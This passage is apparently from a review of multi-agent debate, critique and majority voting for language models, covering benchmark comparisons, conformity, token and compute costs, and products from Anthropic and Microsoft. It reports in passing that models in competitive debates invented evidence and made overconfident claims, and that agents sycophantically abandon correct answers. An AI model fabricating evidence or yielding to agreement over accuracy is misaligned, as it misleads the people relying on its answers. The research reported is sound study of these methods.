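In Du and colleagues' procedure, an agent should give up a wrong answer as soon as it meets a good argument, but in a debate for oversight, the debater with the wrong answer keeps defending it. The measure of success in an oversight debate is how often the judge picks the right side. Liang and colleagues' method resembles an oversight debate in having two sides and a judge, but its judge can read everything the debaters can, and its purpose is to produce an answer.

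According to Qian, a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than when answering directly if the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Without that information gap, the results were mixed, and extra rounds of debate brought no significant benefit. A judge who can read the article has less need for debaters to find the relevant passage.

### Systems in use

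Commercial products use several models mostly to divide up work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the research feature of its assistant Claude. A lead agent plans the research and creates subagents, typically three to five at a time, each with its own assignment. They search the web in parallel and report back. The lead agent combines their findings and decides whether to request more research. Finally, a separate agent goes through the report and its sources to add citations.

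The subagents work on different parts of a question, so they have no competing answers to compare or debate, and they cannot coordinate with one another. There is very little critique, and the closest thing to it is the lead agent's check for gaps. Clear assignments matter more than this check. In an early version, one subagent researched the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

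A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, which can be split into separate searches. Anthropic attributes such gains mainly to the system's ability to spend more tokens on a problem, and the published result doesn't include a comparison with a single agent given the same token budget. The result supports dividing large searches among agents, but it doesn't show that having models check one another helps.

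Microsoft sells a tool closer to the methods in this section, called Researcher, as part of Microsoft Copilot. In its Critique mode, a GPT model writes a report and Claude then reviews and improves it. Claude checks the report's structure and completeness, and whether reputable sources support the key statements. Microsoft was still offering Critique through an early-access programme when it wrote its guide to the feature.

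In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026), Microsoft reports that Critique scored 7.0 points higher on DRACO, a set of 100 complex research tasks, than Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the benchmark's original paper. Microsoft took its rivals' scores from that paper instead of rerunning their systems. More importantly, it compared Critique with another company's product, not with Researcher without the review. The two products differ in many ways, so the result doesn't show how much of the lead came from the critique.

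A second mode, Model Council, gives the same question to GPT and Claude at the same time. Each writes a complete report without access to the other's, and a summary then lists where the reports agree, where they differ and what each adds. Microsoft leaves the user to choose one report or combine them. Writing the reports separately prevents one model's answer from causing the other to abandon a correct one, but the user has to work out which report is right when they conflict.

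## Does debate beat independent answers and a majority vote?

Debate usually doesn't beat a majority vote among independent answers if both methods get the same amount of computation. Debate often beats a single answer, but so does the vote, and in most controlled tests the vote matches the debate or does better. Debate looks most promising when a minority of the agents already have the right answer and the others can check the argument for it.

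### Giving both methods the same budget

A debate with $N$ agents and $T$ exchanges generates $N(T+1)$ answers. If three agents answer and then revise twice, that makes nine, so the obvious comparison is a vote among nine independent answers. This still favours debate, because its agents also spend tokens reading one another's work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many independent answers would cost as many tokens as the whole debate:

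$$k = N(T+1) + T\,N(N-1)\,r$$

Here $r$ is the answer's share of the combined prompt and answer tokens in one independent attempt. If the prompt and answer are equally long, $r$ is one half, and the three-agent debate uses as many tokens as 15 independent attempts.

If a vote does as well as a debate with fewer tokens, the discussion was a poor use of the extra ones. To show that discussion helps, a debate has to beat a vote that uses at least as much computation, and many published comparisons don't meet that standard. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies of multi-agent systems. The systems beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared or reversed when the single model could sample several answers. On average, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower than sampled or budget-matched baselines.

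### Counting the answers a debate starts with

Choi and colleagues ran a particularly clean test. Five agents answer a question before any of them reads another's work, so the researchers simply counted those opening answers and compared the result with the vote at the end of the debate. With two exchanges, the debate generates 15 answers and the opening vote uses only five of them. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5 7B:

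| Benchmark | One answer | Full debate, two exchanges | Vote among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
| MMLU, formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| CommonSenseQA | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 |
| HH-RLHF (predicting people's preferences) | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 |
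| Mean | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |

No other form of debate tested averaged more than 73.8%. But voting's lead came entirely from the two mathematical tasks. On the other five, debate was ahead by an average of 1.3 points, a small gain for three times as many answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, voting averaged 72.4% and the best form of debate 69.9%, and voting's lead did not depend on the mathematical tasks.

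Longer debates did worse, with Qwen's average falling from 73.8% after two exchanges to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five. Choi and colleagues also tried a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that voting still accounted for most of the gain.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, made the same before-and-after comparison with teams of three, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They tested ten teams on three benchmarks. Accuracy fell after debate in 21 of 30 cases, including all ten on CommonSenseQA, but on GSM8K debate raised accuracy for six of the ten teams.

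### Twenty-three open models

The broadest test so far is by Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. They ran more than 5,500 debates and controls on 23 open models from eleven families, most of them between 0.6 and 35 billion parameters. In the main experiment, three copies of a model answered and then revised twice, and the control was a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. Each benchmark had 100 questions, and the figures are averages over the models:

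| Benchmark | One answer | Vote among nine | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 |
| Mean | 80.4 | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.9 |

Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points except on arithmetic, where there was little room to improve. It tied with majority vote on three benchmarks and lost to it by 2.3 points on CommonSenseQA. The two methods generated about the same number of tokens, but counting input as well, debate used 3.4 times as many. The same total would have allowed a vote over about 30 answers instead of nine.

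In ten teams of mixed models, discussion raised accuracy from 84.6% for the opening answers to 87.2% after one exchange, and accuracy then stayed flat through five rounds. Agents changed wrong answers to right ones more often (7.6% of cases) than the reverse (4.0%). But extra independent answers bring a similar improvement without any exchange.

Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that can make debate look worse than it is. A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, and a debate transcript grows every round. When models that reason at length reached this limit, they returned empty answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate's deficit against the vote fell from 1.8 points to less than 0.1 after the researchers reran the affected cases with a higher limit. The table uses the corrected runs. Older experiments that reported large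 losses from long debates may have had the same fault.

### Do different models make a better team?

Ferreira and colleagues tested debate between different models rather than copies of a single model. They built 80 teams of three models and compared each team's debate with a vote among nine answers from the same three models. Debate averaged 88.4% and voting 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 points before rounding. On a second set of questions, the difference was 0.93 points. Debate won only 83 of the 320 comparisons, though many of the rest were ties. Larger teams, with five agents drawn from four models, did about as well as a vote among 15 answers.

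Mixing models still helped some of the weaker teams. In 19 cases, a debating team beat its best member by at least 10 points. But votes among the same models gained more in those cases, an average of 16.4 points against 13.5 for debate. So different models can make up for one another's errors, and a vote is enough to get the benefit.

A team's accuracy depended mostly on how strong its members were. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, while teams of three weak ones averaged 75.6%. This is a problem for any method that adds models for variety. Qian cites Self-MoA as evidence that combining repeated answers from one strong model can beat combining answers from several models.

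Adding weaker models can make a team less accurate than its best model alone. Wynn and colleagues tested a team of GPT-4o-mini and two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. The team scored 65.0% by majority vote and 68.0% after a debate, but GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% alone. The two Llama copies could outvote it, and the debate recovered only 3.0 of the 17.6 points lost.

Personas hurt most of the models. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unusual ones, including a Zen master who speaks in koans, and gave each agent in a team a different persona. This lowered the average score from 84.4% to 81.9%. To find out whether variety was the cause, they then tested teams ranging from three near-identical personas to three very different ones. The near-identical teams did worst, scoring 4.3 points below plain debate on GSM8K and 7.3 below on CommonSenseQA. Very different personas recovered part of the loss,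 so the harm came from playing a role, not from variety. Stronger models lost less, which fits the researchers' view that a role takes up capacity a small model needs to answer the question.

### How discussion loses right answers

An agent that reads confident answers from several peers may give up its own correct answer. Researchers call this conformity when the agent follows the group, and sycophancy when it tends to agree with whoever it is talking to.

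In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured this in teams of ten identical agents over three rounds. One control group revised their answers alone, with the same instructions but no peer answers. Another read reasoning about unrelated problems. Every team's final answer was the most common one among its ten agents. GSM-Hard is GSM8K with larger and stranger numbers, and MMLU-Hard is a set of difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics:

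| Benchmark and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

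Debate did worse than revising alone in all six rows, although the Llama differences could be due to chance. In five rows it also did worse than reading about unrelated problems, so the peers' reasoning brought no visible benefit. Agents saw at most 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, which may have hurt debate by cutting off the steps they needed to check.

On MMLU-Hard, Qwen agents adopted their peers' most common answer 85.5% of the time. By the end, 90% of the agents in a typical team agreed, compared with 82% when agents revised alone, but the team's accuracy was six points lower. On GSM-Hard, agents adopted their peers' most common answer almost as often when they read two peers (69%) as when they read nine (73%).

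Ministral failed differently. When its agents had a right answer on GSM-Hard, they abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses. But the agents also agreed with one another less than agents working alone did, so the extra text seems to have confused rather than persuaded them.

As with self-correction, the effect of such changes depends on how often the agents were right to begin with. If a round of discussion corrects a share $a$ of the wrong agents and misleads a share $b$ of the right ones, average accuracy rises only if the share of agents initially right is below $a/(a+b)$. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives this threshold assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay constant. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured $a$ as 18.8% and $b$ as 6.9% for Qwen on GSM-Hard, so discussion should help agents that are right less than 73% of the time. For Ministral on the same benchmark, the threshold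 is only 13%.

Qwen's agents were below their threshold, yet the team did worse than agents revising alone, probably because voting works best when the voters make different mistakes. If five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 68% of the time. If discussion raises each agent's accuracy to 65% but leads all five to the same answer, the majority's accuracy falls to 65%.

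Even when an agent still has the right answer after the discussion, the others can outvote it. On GSM-Hard, at least one Ministral agent had the right answer at the end for 53.0% of the problems, but the team returned it for only 20.7%. The similar gaps on MMLU-Hard are weaker evidence, because when ten agents choose among four options, at least one will often be right by luck.

Wynn and colleagues found that agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. This is a serious weakness, since debate is supposed to protect a right answer that only one agent holds. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling the agents that each correct answer earned a payoff and that their goal was to maximise the total. These instructions made no significant difference, and in many cases agents gave up right answers more often.

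Bertalanič and Fortuna blame RLHF for much of this behaviour, because it can teach a model to agree with the user. That is plausible, but all three of their models had been trained to follow instructions, so they couldn't compare them with versions that lacked this training. Discussion can also do individual agents more good than harm. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by almost two to one, although Wynn and colleagues found the opposite with older models.

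### When a minority has the right answer

A vote can't return a correct answer that only one agent in four has given if the other three agree on a wrong one. Discussion can, if the one agent's argument convinces the rest. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, build their account of debate on this possibility. They sort questions into three groups by the agents' opening answers:

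- The vote is right. Let $V$ be the share of these questions, and $L$ the share of them that the discussion spoils.
- The vote is wrong, but at least one agent is right. Let $H$ be the share of these questions, which Zhao and colleagues call recoverable headroom, and $R$ the share of them that the discussion recovers.
- No agent is right. Let $U$ be the share of these questions, and $I$ the share of them for which the discussion produces a new, correct answer.

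The gain over the vote is then

$$G = HR + UI - VL$$

In words, it is the recovered answers plus the newly found ones, minus the damaged ones. For example, take 100 questions on which the opening vote gets 72 right. On 12 others, a minority has the right answer, and on the remaining 16 nobody does. Suppose the discussion recovers 6 of the 12, finds 1 of the 16 and spoils 3 of the 72:

$$G = 0.12 \times \tfrac{6}{12} + 0.16 \times \tfrac{1}{16} - 0.72 \times \tfrac{3}{72} = 0.06 + 0.01 - 0.03 = 0.04$$

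The team finishes with 76 right answers instead of 72. If the discussion had made 7 of the 72 wrong, the gain would have been zero. Because there are six times as many right votes to lose as minority answers to recover, a loss rate just under 10% cancels a recovery rate of 50%.

The sizes of the three groups come from one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, which used four agents based on Qwen3 4B and 300 MMLU questions, but the recovery and damage rates are invented. The actual accuracy in that experiment rose from 72.3% to 76.3%. The share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly fell from 84.0% to 76.3% after five rounds. So the team adopted some correct answers that only a minority of agents had given at first, and lost others as the agents came to agree.

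The equation is true by definition, so it doesn't show whether discussion can reliably recover minority answers. Zhao and colleagues tested that directly. For each of two models and two benchmarks, they took 50 debates that opened with at least one right and one wrong answer. They kept the candidate answers fixed and changed only the messages that one agent read. The agent was right 32.5% of the time on average with neutral messages and 65.5% with three messages supporting the right answer.

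The agents might simply follow any three messages that agree. A further test removed the answers from the messages and compared correct reasoning with wrong reasoning of the same length. Correct reasoning made both models more inclined towards the right answer on both benchmarks. This is good evidence that agents respond partly to the content of an argument and not just to the number of peers behind it. Accuracy rose by more than 50 points for OLMo 3 7B, but by only 14 and 4 points for Qwen3 4B.

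Debate's advantage over a larger vote is less impressive. Over eight sets of questions, ordinary debate with Qwen3 4B averaged 74.8% and a vote among 20 answers averaged 71.6%. Most of this 3.2-point lead came from one set of 60 questions on moral scenarios, where debate got 30 right and the vote got 18. Without that set, the lead was 0.8 points. With OLMo 3 7B, debate led by 1.9 points overall but trailed by three points on MATH-500.

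Zhao and colleagues improved the results further by choosing agents that were right on different questions. They made many copies of a model, added a little random noise to each copy's weights, and picked four to work together. When they used known answers to guide the choice, Qwen's average rose to 77.0%. A vote among altered copies already reached 75.5%, so much of the improvement came from the choice of agents.

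### Can disagreement show when to debate?

If debate helps only on some questions, a system could vote first and hold a debate only where it looks useful. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, looked for a signal in the votes themselves. They compared three votes with a debate between two agents, allowing each method up to 960 generated tokens. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B on 300 questions from MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several passages:

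| Three votes | Questions | Fixed by debate | Broken by debate | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 | −1 |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 | −3 |
| All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 | +14 |

Debate was clearly worthwhile only when all three votes differed. In those cases there was no majority to follow, so the vote was right just 16% of the time and debate could overturn few correct answers. Ministral 3 8B showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Holding a debate only on such questions beat the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but both gains could be due to chance. Debate also generated several times as many tokens as voting on this benchmark, and using those tokens to collect more votes might have done as well.

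This rule also misses many of the questions that debate fixes. Hu and colleagues write that 66% of those questions had unanimous but wrong votes, but their table shows 17 of 47, or 36%. The figure reaches 66% only if two-to-one votes are included.

On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy was 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with voting. Each debater had at most 192 tokens for its opening answer, which may have been too few to finish the working, while each answer in the vote could use up to 320.

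### Finding errors together

Debate did best against a matched vote on a different kind of task, judging whether another model's answer contained a mistake. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of different models discuss the answer, and a judge model read the discussion and decided. Different models often notice different errors, so each may point out errors the other missed.

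The instructions greatly affected how the models argued. In a competitive debate, each model tried to win, and the transcripts contained invented evidence and overconfident claims. When the models sought agreement, they repeated each other and dropped useful objections. Chen and colleagues designed a third, collaborative version, in which they told the models to quote their evidence, add points the other had missed, accept the other's good points and look for weaknesses in their own case. The models discuss an answer only if their first verdicts differ.

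The F2 score combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, and gives more weight to finding errors. Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 alone and Llama 3.1 70B scored 77.3. Together they scored 83.5 when they collaborated, 82.1 when they sought agreement and 62.1 when they competed. In a separate comparison, a vote using both models levelled off at about 82, even with 28 calls, while collaborative debate scored 86.3.

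So discussion can beat a vote that uses as much computation, at least on this task, but the size of the gain depends on the measure. F2 favors models that flag many answers. If 60% of the answers contained errors, a program that flagged all of them would score 88. On F1, which weighs precision and recall equally, the pair's lead over GPT-4o-mini alone was 1.4 points instead of 4.1. The partner also has to be good enough. GPT-4o-mini paired with the weaker Mistral Small scored 79.4 over ten runs, below the 81.0 it scored alone.

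Results on other tasks were mixed. Collaborative debate between Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did not beat Qwen alone on GSM8K. On AIME 2024, it solved six of 30 problems, compared with four for Qwen alone. It also cut the success rate of harmful requests to nearly zero, from about 10% or more for either model alone, although a system that refused every request would do as well on that test.

### Debate against one long answer

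A single agent could also spend a debate's budget on thinking for longer. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, compared the two at the same number of generated tokens:

| Model and benchmark | One long answer | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 88.9 | 93.7 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Pro | 49.5 | 49.8 | +0.2 |
| Falcon3 7B, GSM8K | 81.5 | 91.4 | +9.9 |
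| Falcon3 7B, MMLU-Pro | 46.5 | 55.3 | +8.9 |

Debate was ahead in all four cases, but these models could not make much use of the extra tokens. They were allowed up to 8,192 and stopped improving at about 275 on GSM8K and 535 on MMLU-Pro. A model trained to reason at length might do better, and Nguyen and colleagues note that the single agent did better in an earlier comparison at equal thinking budgets. They also found that voting gave the same advantage as debate without any exchange of messages.

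In their main experiment, majority voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 combinations of team size and token limit. The experiment tested five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on four benchmarks. By a stricter statistical test, voting was reliably better in 57% of the combinations and debate in 0.5%, with no reliable difference in the rest.

Much of this comes from how they set the limit. Each agent had one allowance for both reading and thinking. With an allowance of $W$ tokens, a question of $q$ tokens, $n$ agents, messages of $m$ tokens and a small overhead $c$, the room left for thinking is

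$$g = W - q - (n-1)\,m - c$$

Messages averaged about 320 tokens, so each agent in a team of eight would have to read about 2,240 tokens. That exceeds the smallest allowance of 1,200, at which accuracy collapsed. With an allowance of 6,000, thousands of tokens were left for thinking, and the gap between the methods fell below one point. The 93% figure is therefore partly a result of tight limits. When each agent has plenty of room to think, the methods should perform about equally.

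### Open-ended answers and larger models

For essays and other answers that a program can't count, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests comparing debate, at the same total number of tokens, with independent drafts followed by one model call that picks or merges them. This is essentially a two-layer Mixture-of-Agents. If debate did no better, independent drafts would be preferable because they are simpler and avoid conformity until the last step. Where a good reward model exists, best-of-$N$ is another fair comparison.

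Ferreira and colleagues included one open-ended task, writing biographies of 40 computer scientists. Three judge models compared each claim with a reference article. Among the claims that the judges could check, 54.6% were correct for a single biography, 55.6% after a debate and 64.6% when the researchers pooled nine independent biographies. These figures don't support their conclusion that reading other agents' biographies made the writing less accurate, because a biography written after a debate was slightly more accurate than one written alone. Nine independent biographies should also be no more accurate on average than one, so the higher score probably comes from the way the researchers pooled them, which is a reason to try pooling.

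Most of these experiments used small models, partly because large ones already get nearly everything right on benchmarks such as GSM8K, which leaves debate little to improve. Larger models might be better at judging an argument and less easily swayed by a wrong one. The largest model Ferreira and colleagues tested, Llama 4 Scout, scored 87% on MMLU in debates with very different personas and 83% in a matched vote. On CommonSenseQA, it scored 91% in the debates and 89% in the vote. Each test had 100 questions, so the differences were four questions on MMLU and two on CommonSenseQA.

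## What do these methods cost, and when is training cheaper?

Most of the matched budgets described so far count the tokens a model generates, but not the prompt tokens it reads, the time the user waits, or the cost of the hardware. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Tokens generated and tokens read

Take a 100-token question and answers of 300 tokens each. Nine independent samples read the question nine times and generate 2,700 tokens. Three agents that debate for three rounds also generate nine answers, but if each keeps the full history in its prompt, they read far more:

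| | Read | Generated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine independent samples | 900 | 2,700 | 3,600 |
| Debate, round 1 | 300 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Debate, round 2 | 3,000 | 900 | 3,900 |
| Debate, round 3 | 5,700 | 900 | 6,600 |
| Debate, all rounds | 9,000 | 2,700 | 11,700 |

In round 2, each agent reads the question and three answers, which is 1,000 tokens. In round 3 it reads the question and six answers, which is 1,900. With $N$ agents, $R$ rounds, a question of $q$ tokens and answers of $L$ tokens, the number of tokens read is

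$$NRq + \tfrac{1}{2}\,N^2R(R-1)\,L$$

Large debates are expensive because of the $N^2$ term. Six agents would generate twice as many tokens as three but read almost four times as many (34,200). Keeping only the latest round of answers would cut the three-agent total from 11,700 to 9,000 tokens.

The debate in the table uses 3.25 times as many tokens as the nine samples, close to the ratio of 3.4 that Ferreira and colleagues measured in their 23-model study. Their ratio ranged from 2.3 on arithmetic to 4.1 on biographies. In both their study and the example, debate used about ten times as many input tokens as voting.

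Debate can generate fewer tokens than sampling when models reason at length. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, debate typically generated 0.6 times as many tokens as the nine samples, because agents reached a conclusion sooner after reading their peers' answers. But with up to 40,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, the prompts in round 3 grew to more than 100,000 tokens, close to the most the researchers' set-up could handle.

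Critique has the same problem as debate. Suppose Self-Refine runs for three rounds, writes 300-token critiques and keeps everything in its prompt. Over seven calls, the model generates 2,100 tokens and reads 7,000, whereas it would read 700 to produce seven independent samples. The worked examples in Self-Refine's prompts would add more input tokens, since the model rereads them at every call.

Counting only generated tokens therefore understates the compute these methods use. Mirzaei first counted that way, then calculated the input tokens for best-of-8, in which the model reads all eight of its solutions before picking one. Best-of-8 used 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens per generated token, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for voting. When the budget included both kinds of token, best-of-8 trailed voting by 9.1 points instead of 7.7 for the 1.5B model on GSM8K, and by 16.8 points instead of 14.1 for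 the 3B model on MATH-500. At 7B the difference remained too small to distinguish from zero. Mirzaei had not stored the text needed to count input tokens for Self-Refine, Reflexion and debate, but all three have the model reread material that voting does not, so including those tokens could only make their results worse.

### Waiting time and money

Independent samples can run at the same time, but a critique can't start until the draft is finished, and a rewrite can't start until the critique is finished. On a workstation with two graphics cards, Ferreira and colleagues' debates took 1.6 times as long as nine samples, or about 20 minutes per batch of questions instead of 12. With enough hardware to run all the samples at once, a vote among them would take about as long as one answer, and a three-round debate would take at least three times as long.

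TPO, the method that uses a reward model to guide written critiques, lets a developer get results sooner by using more computation. Li and colleagues found that two rounds with 15 answers each reached about the same reward score as four rounds with five answers each. Counting the first batch of answers and the critique steps, the two-round version makes 49 model calls rather than 33, but it finishes in seven consecutive steps rather than 13.

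The price gap between debate and voting is usually smaller than the token gap, because model providers tend to charge more for output than for input. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the debate in the example costs about 1.6 times as much as the vote, although it uses 3.25 times as many tokens.

Prompt caching narrows the gap further. The provider stores its computation for the start of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins with the same text. Of the 9,000 tokens that the debaters read, 5,300 repeat text the model has already processed. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price and the cache catches every repeat, the debate costs about 1.3 times as much as the vote. Developers have to add new messages at the end of the prompt, because the provider can't reuse its computation for anything that follows a change.

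### The break-even with training

Training takes a lot of compute up front but adds almost none per query, while a feedback loop skips the upfront compute and uses extra compute on every query. Li and colleagues estimated both for the same 70-billion-parameter model in PFLOPs, which here measure total work rather than speed. One PFLOP is a quadrillion ($10^{15}$) arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Training the model with DPO on 64,000 examples took about 72,840 PFLOPs, and answering one query with TPO took about 9.3.

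| Queries | TPO, PFLOPs | Compared with the DPO training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 0.013% |
| 1,000 | 9,300 | 13% |
| 7,832 | 72,840 | 100% |
| 100,000 | 930,000 | 13 times |
| 1,000,000 | 9,300,000 | 128 times |

Li and colleagues say that TPO uses "less than 0.01%" of the compute that training does. The correct figure is 0.013%, but the bigger problem is that they compare a single query with a training run that serves every later query. After about 7,800 queries, which a busy service might receive in an hour, TPO has used as much compute as training.

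The estimate leaves out compute on both sides, including what the trained model uses to answer each query. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per weight for every token it processes, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 0.57 PFLOPs for 4,096 tokens, the maximum length that Li and colleagues assumed for TPO. Subtracting that from TPO's compute leaves 8.7 extra PFLOPs per query and raises the break-even point to about 8,300 queries.

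A larger omission is the compute needed to generate the training data. Li and colleagues sampled five answers to each training prompt, about 320,000 in all. If each answer ran to the 2,048-token maximum they used for training, generating them would take about 92,000 PFLOPs, more than the training run. Including this compute raises the break-even point to about 19,000 queries. Failed runs, tests of different settings and staff time would raise it further.

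Li and colleagues don't mention the computation TPO uses to score 15 answers per query with the reward model, and the operation count doesn't measure how long the user waits. Generating text one token at a time tends to use hardware less efficiently than training does, so a PFLOP of inference usually costs more than a PFLOP of training. Both methods need the same reward model, so the cost of building it doesn't affect the comparison.

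These corrections change the break-even point by a factor of two or three, which could change the decision for an internal tool that gets 10,000 queries a year but matters little to a service with millions of queries.

### Ways to spend less

The simplest way to use fewer tokens is to end the debate earlier. Ferreira and colleagues found that nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. Ending the example debate after two rounds would cut its total by 56%, from 11,700 tokens to 5,100, because the last round has the longest prompts.

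Voting can stop early too. With nine votes planned, the result is settled once five agree. If a model gives the right answer 90% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, it reaches five matching answers after an average of 5.6 samples. That saves 38% of the samples without changing the winner. A developer who cares about speed can draw five samples at once and request more only if those five disagree.

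A system can also save the discussion for questions that seem to need it. If a first answer costs $C_1$, the discussion costs $C_{\text{extra}}$, and a share $u$ of questions triggers it, the average cost per question is

$$C_1 + u\,C_{\text{extra}}$$

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind called LASE. A leader model answers first. The program then checks the probability the leader assigned to each token of its final answer and how widely it spread its probability over alternatives. If the leader's confidence appears high, the program returns the answer. Otherwise a second agent challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If confidence still appears low, another agent offers support, and an "expert" agent can follow. The leader receives input from only one agent at a time, so the prompts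 stay short.

These are the results on MATH-500, with average tokens per question:

| Method | Gemini 2.0 Flash, accuracy | Tokens | GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 80.0% | 700 | 73.0% | 1,000 |
| Seven votes | 86.4% | 5,200 | 73.8% | 7,300 |
| Debate on every question | 74.8% | 11,800 | 73.8% | 16,100 |
| LASE | 87.2% | 1,100 | 74.2% | 1,800 |

LASE matched the vote's accuracy with about a quarter or a fifth of the tokens. It answered only four more questions correctly out of 500 with Gemini and two more with GPT-4.1 mini, so the main result is the token saving. Oddly, GPT-4.1 mini scored 73.0% on MATH-500, which mixes easy and hard problems, but 79.8% on a separate set containing only the hardest problems of this kind. The program that marked the answers may have missed some correct ones. Yoa and colleagues also didn't test the obvious alternative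 of using the same confidence check but drawing more independent votes instead of starting a discussion.

A model's confidence is a useful but imperfect guide to which answers need review. In Yoa and colleagues' data, 85.5% of answers were right when the model gave every token a probability of at least 0.99, compared with 50.9% when at least one token had a probability below 0.5. A system that doesn't review the confident answers saves most of the money but never re-examines the 14.5% of them that are wrong.

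A stopping rule can also prevent a method from doing any extra work. As described earlier, the smallest model running Reflexion approved all its own answers, so it used only about 600 tokens per question on MATH-500, compared with about 2,600 for the 3B model running the same code. Mirzaei recommends that researchers report how often an adaptive method actually does its extra work, and developers should measure this before setting a budget.

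When a debate does go ahead, the agents can read less. In *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a filter model picked out the messages that disagreed most with one another and with the majority, then passed on only those, unedited. Averaged over six benchmarks, this beat ordinary debate by 2 to 10 points, depending on which of four small models the agents used. The filter has to read all the messages, so the total reduction in reading should be small with three agents and larger with many.

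Choosing the number of agents before running any debates also helps. In their experiments with a shared token allowance, Nguyen and colleagues measured how a single agent's accuracy rose with the number of tokens it had for thinking, and used this to predict the best team size. The predicted sizes came within 1.4 points of the best possible accuracy on average. Always using one agent fell 4.1 points short, and always using the largest team fell 26.8 points short, partly because many of the allowances were very small.

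Finally, a developer can run the loop once on a set of prompts and train a model on the output, which is called distillation. Running TPO on 64,000 prompts would take about 595,000 PFLOPs. If training on the results took as much compute as the DPO run, the total would be about 668,000 PFLOPs, and distillation would use less compute overall than running TPO on every query after about 77,000 queries. A service that already runs TPO can save its answers, so only the training would take extra compute. The distilled model may not keep all of the improvement, so the developer would need to test it against the full loop.

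### What deployed systems use

In Anthropic's 2025 data on its own products, agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. Moving from one agent to several therefore multiplied token use by almost four. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems make economic sense only for tasks valuable enough to justify the added cost, and that they work best when the task splits into many parallel parts. Most coding tasks at the time were harder to split this way than research.

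Anthropic has since applied a team of agents to a coding task that does split well, checking a proposed change to a program for bugs. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that Anthropic runs such a system on nearly every change its engineers propose. Each agent looks for a different type of problem, and a further step tests the findings against the code's actual behavior to remove false alarms. Anthropic reports that a review takes 20 minutes on average and costs more for larger and more complex changes.

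That would be far too slow for a chatbot, but a programmer can do other work in the meantime. Customers pay for reviews separately from their subscription, and they can limit the bill mainly by running fewer reviews. Anthropic warns in its documentation that reviewing every update to a proposed change costs the most, and suggests that busy teams request reviews by hand once a change is ready.

### Which route is cheaper

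The table below extends Li and colleagues' figures to other choices for the same 70-billion-parameter model. It uses their original cost for DPO, without the cost of sampling the training data:

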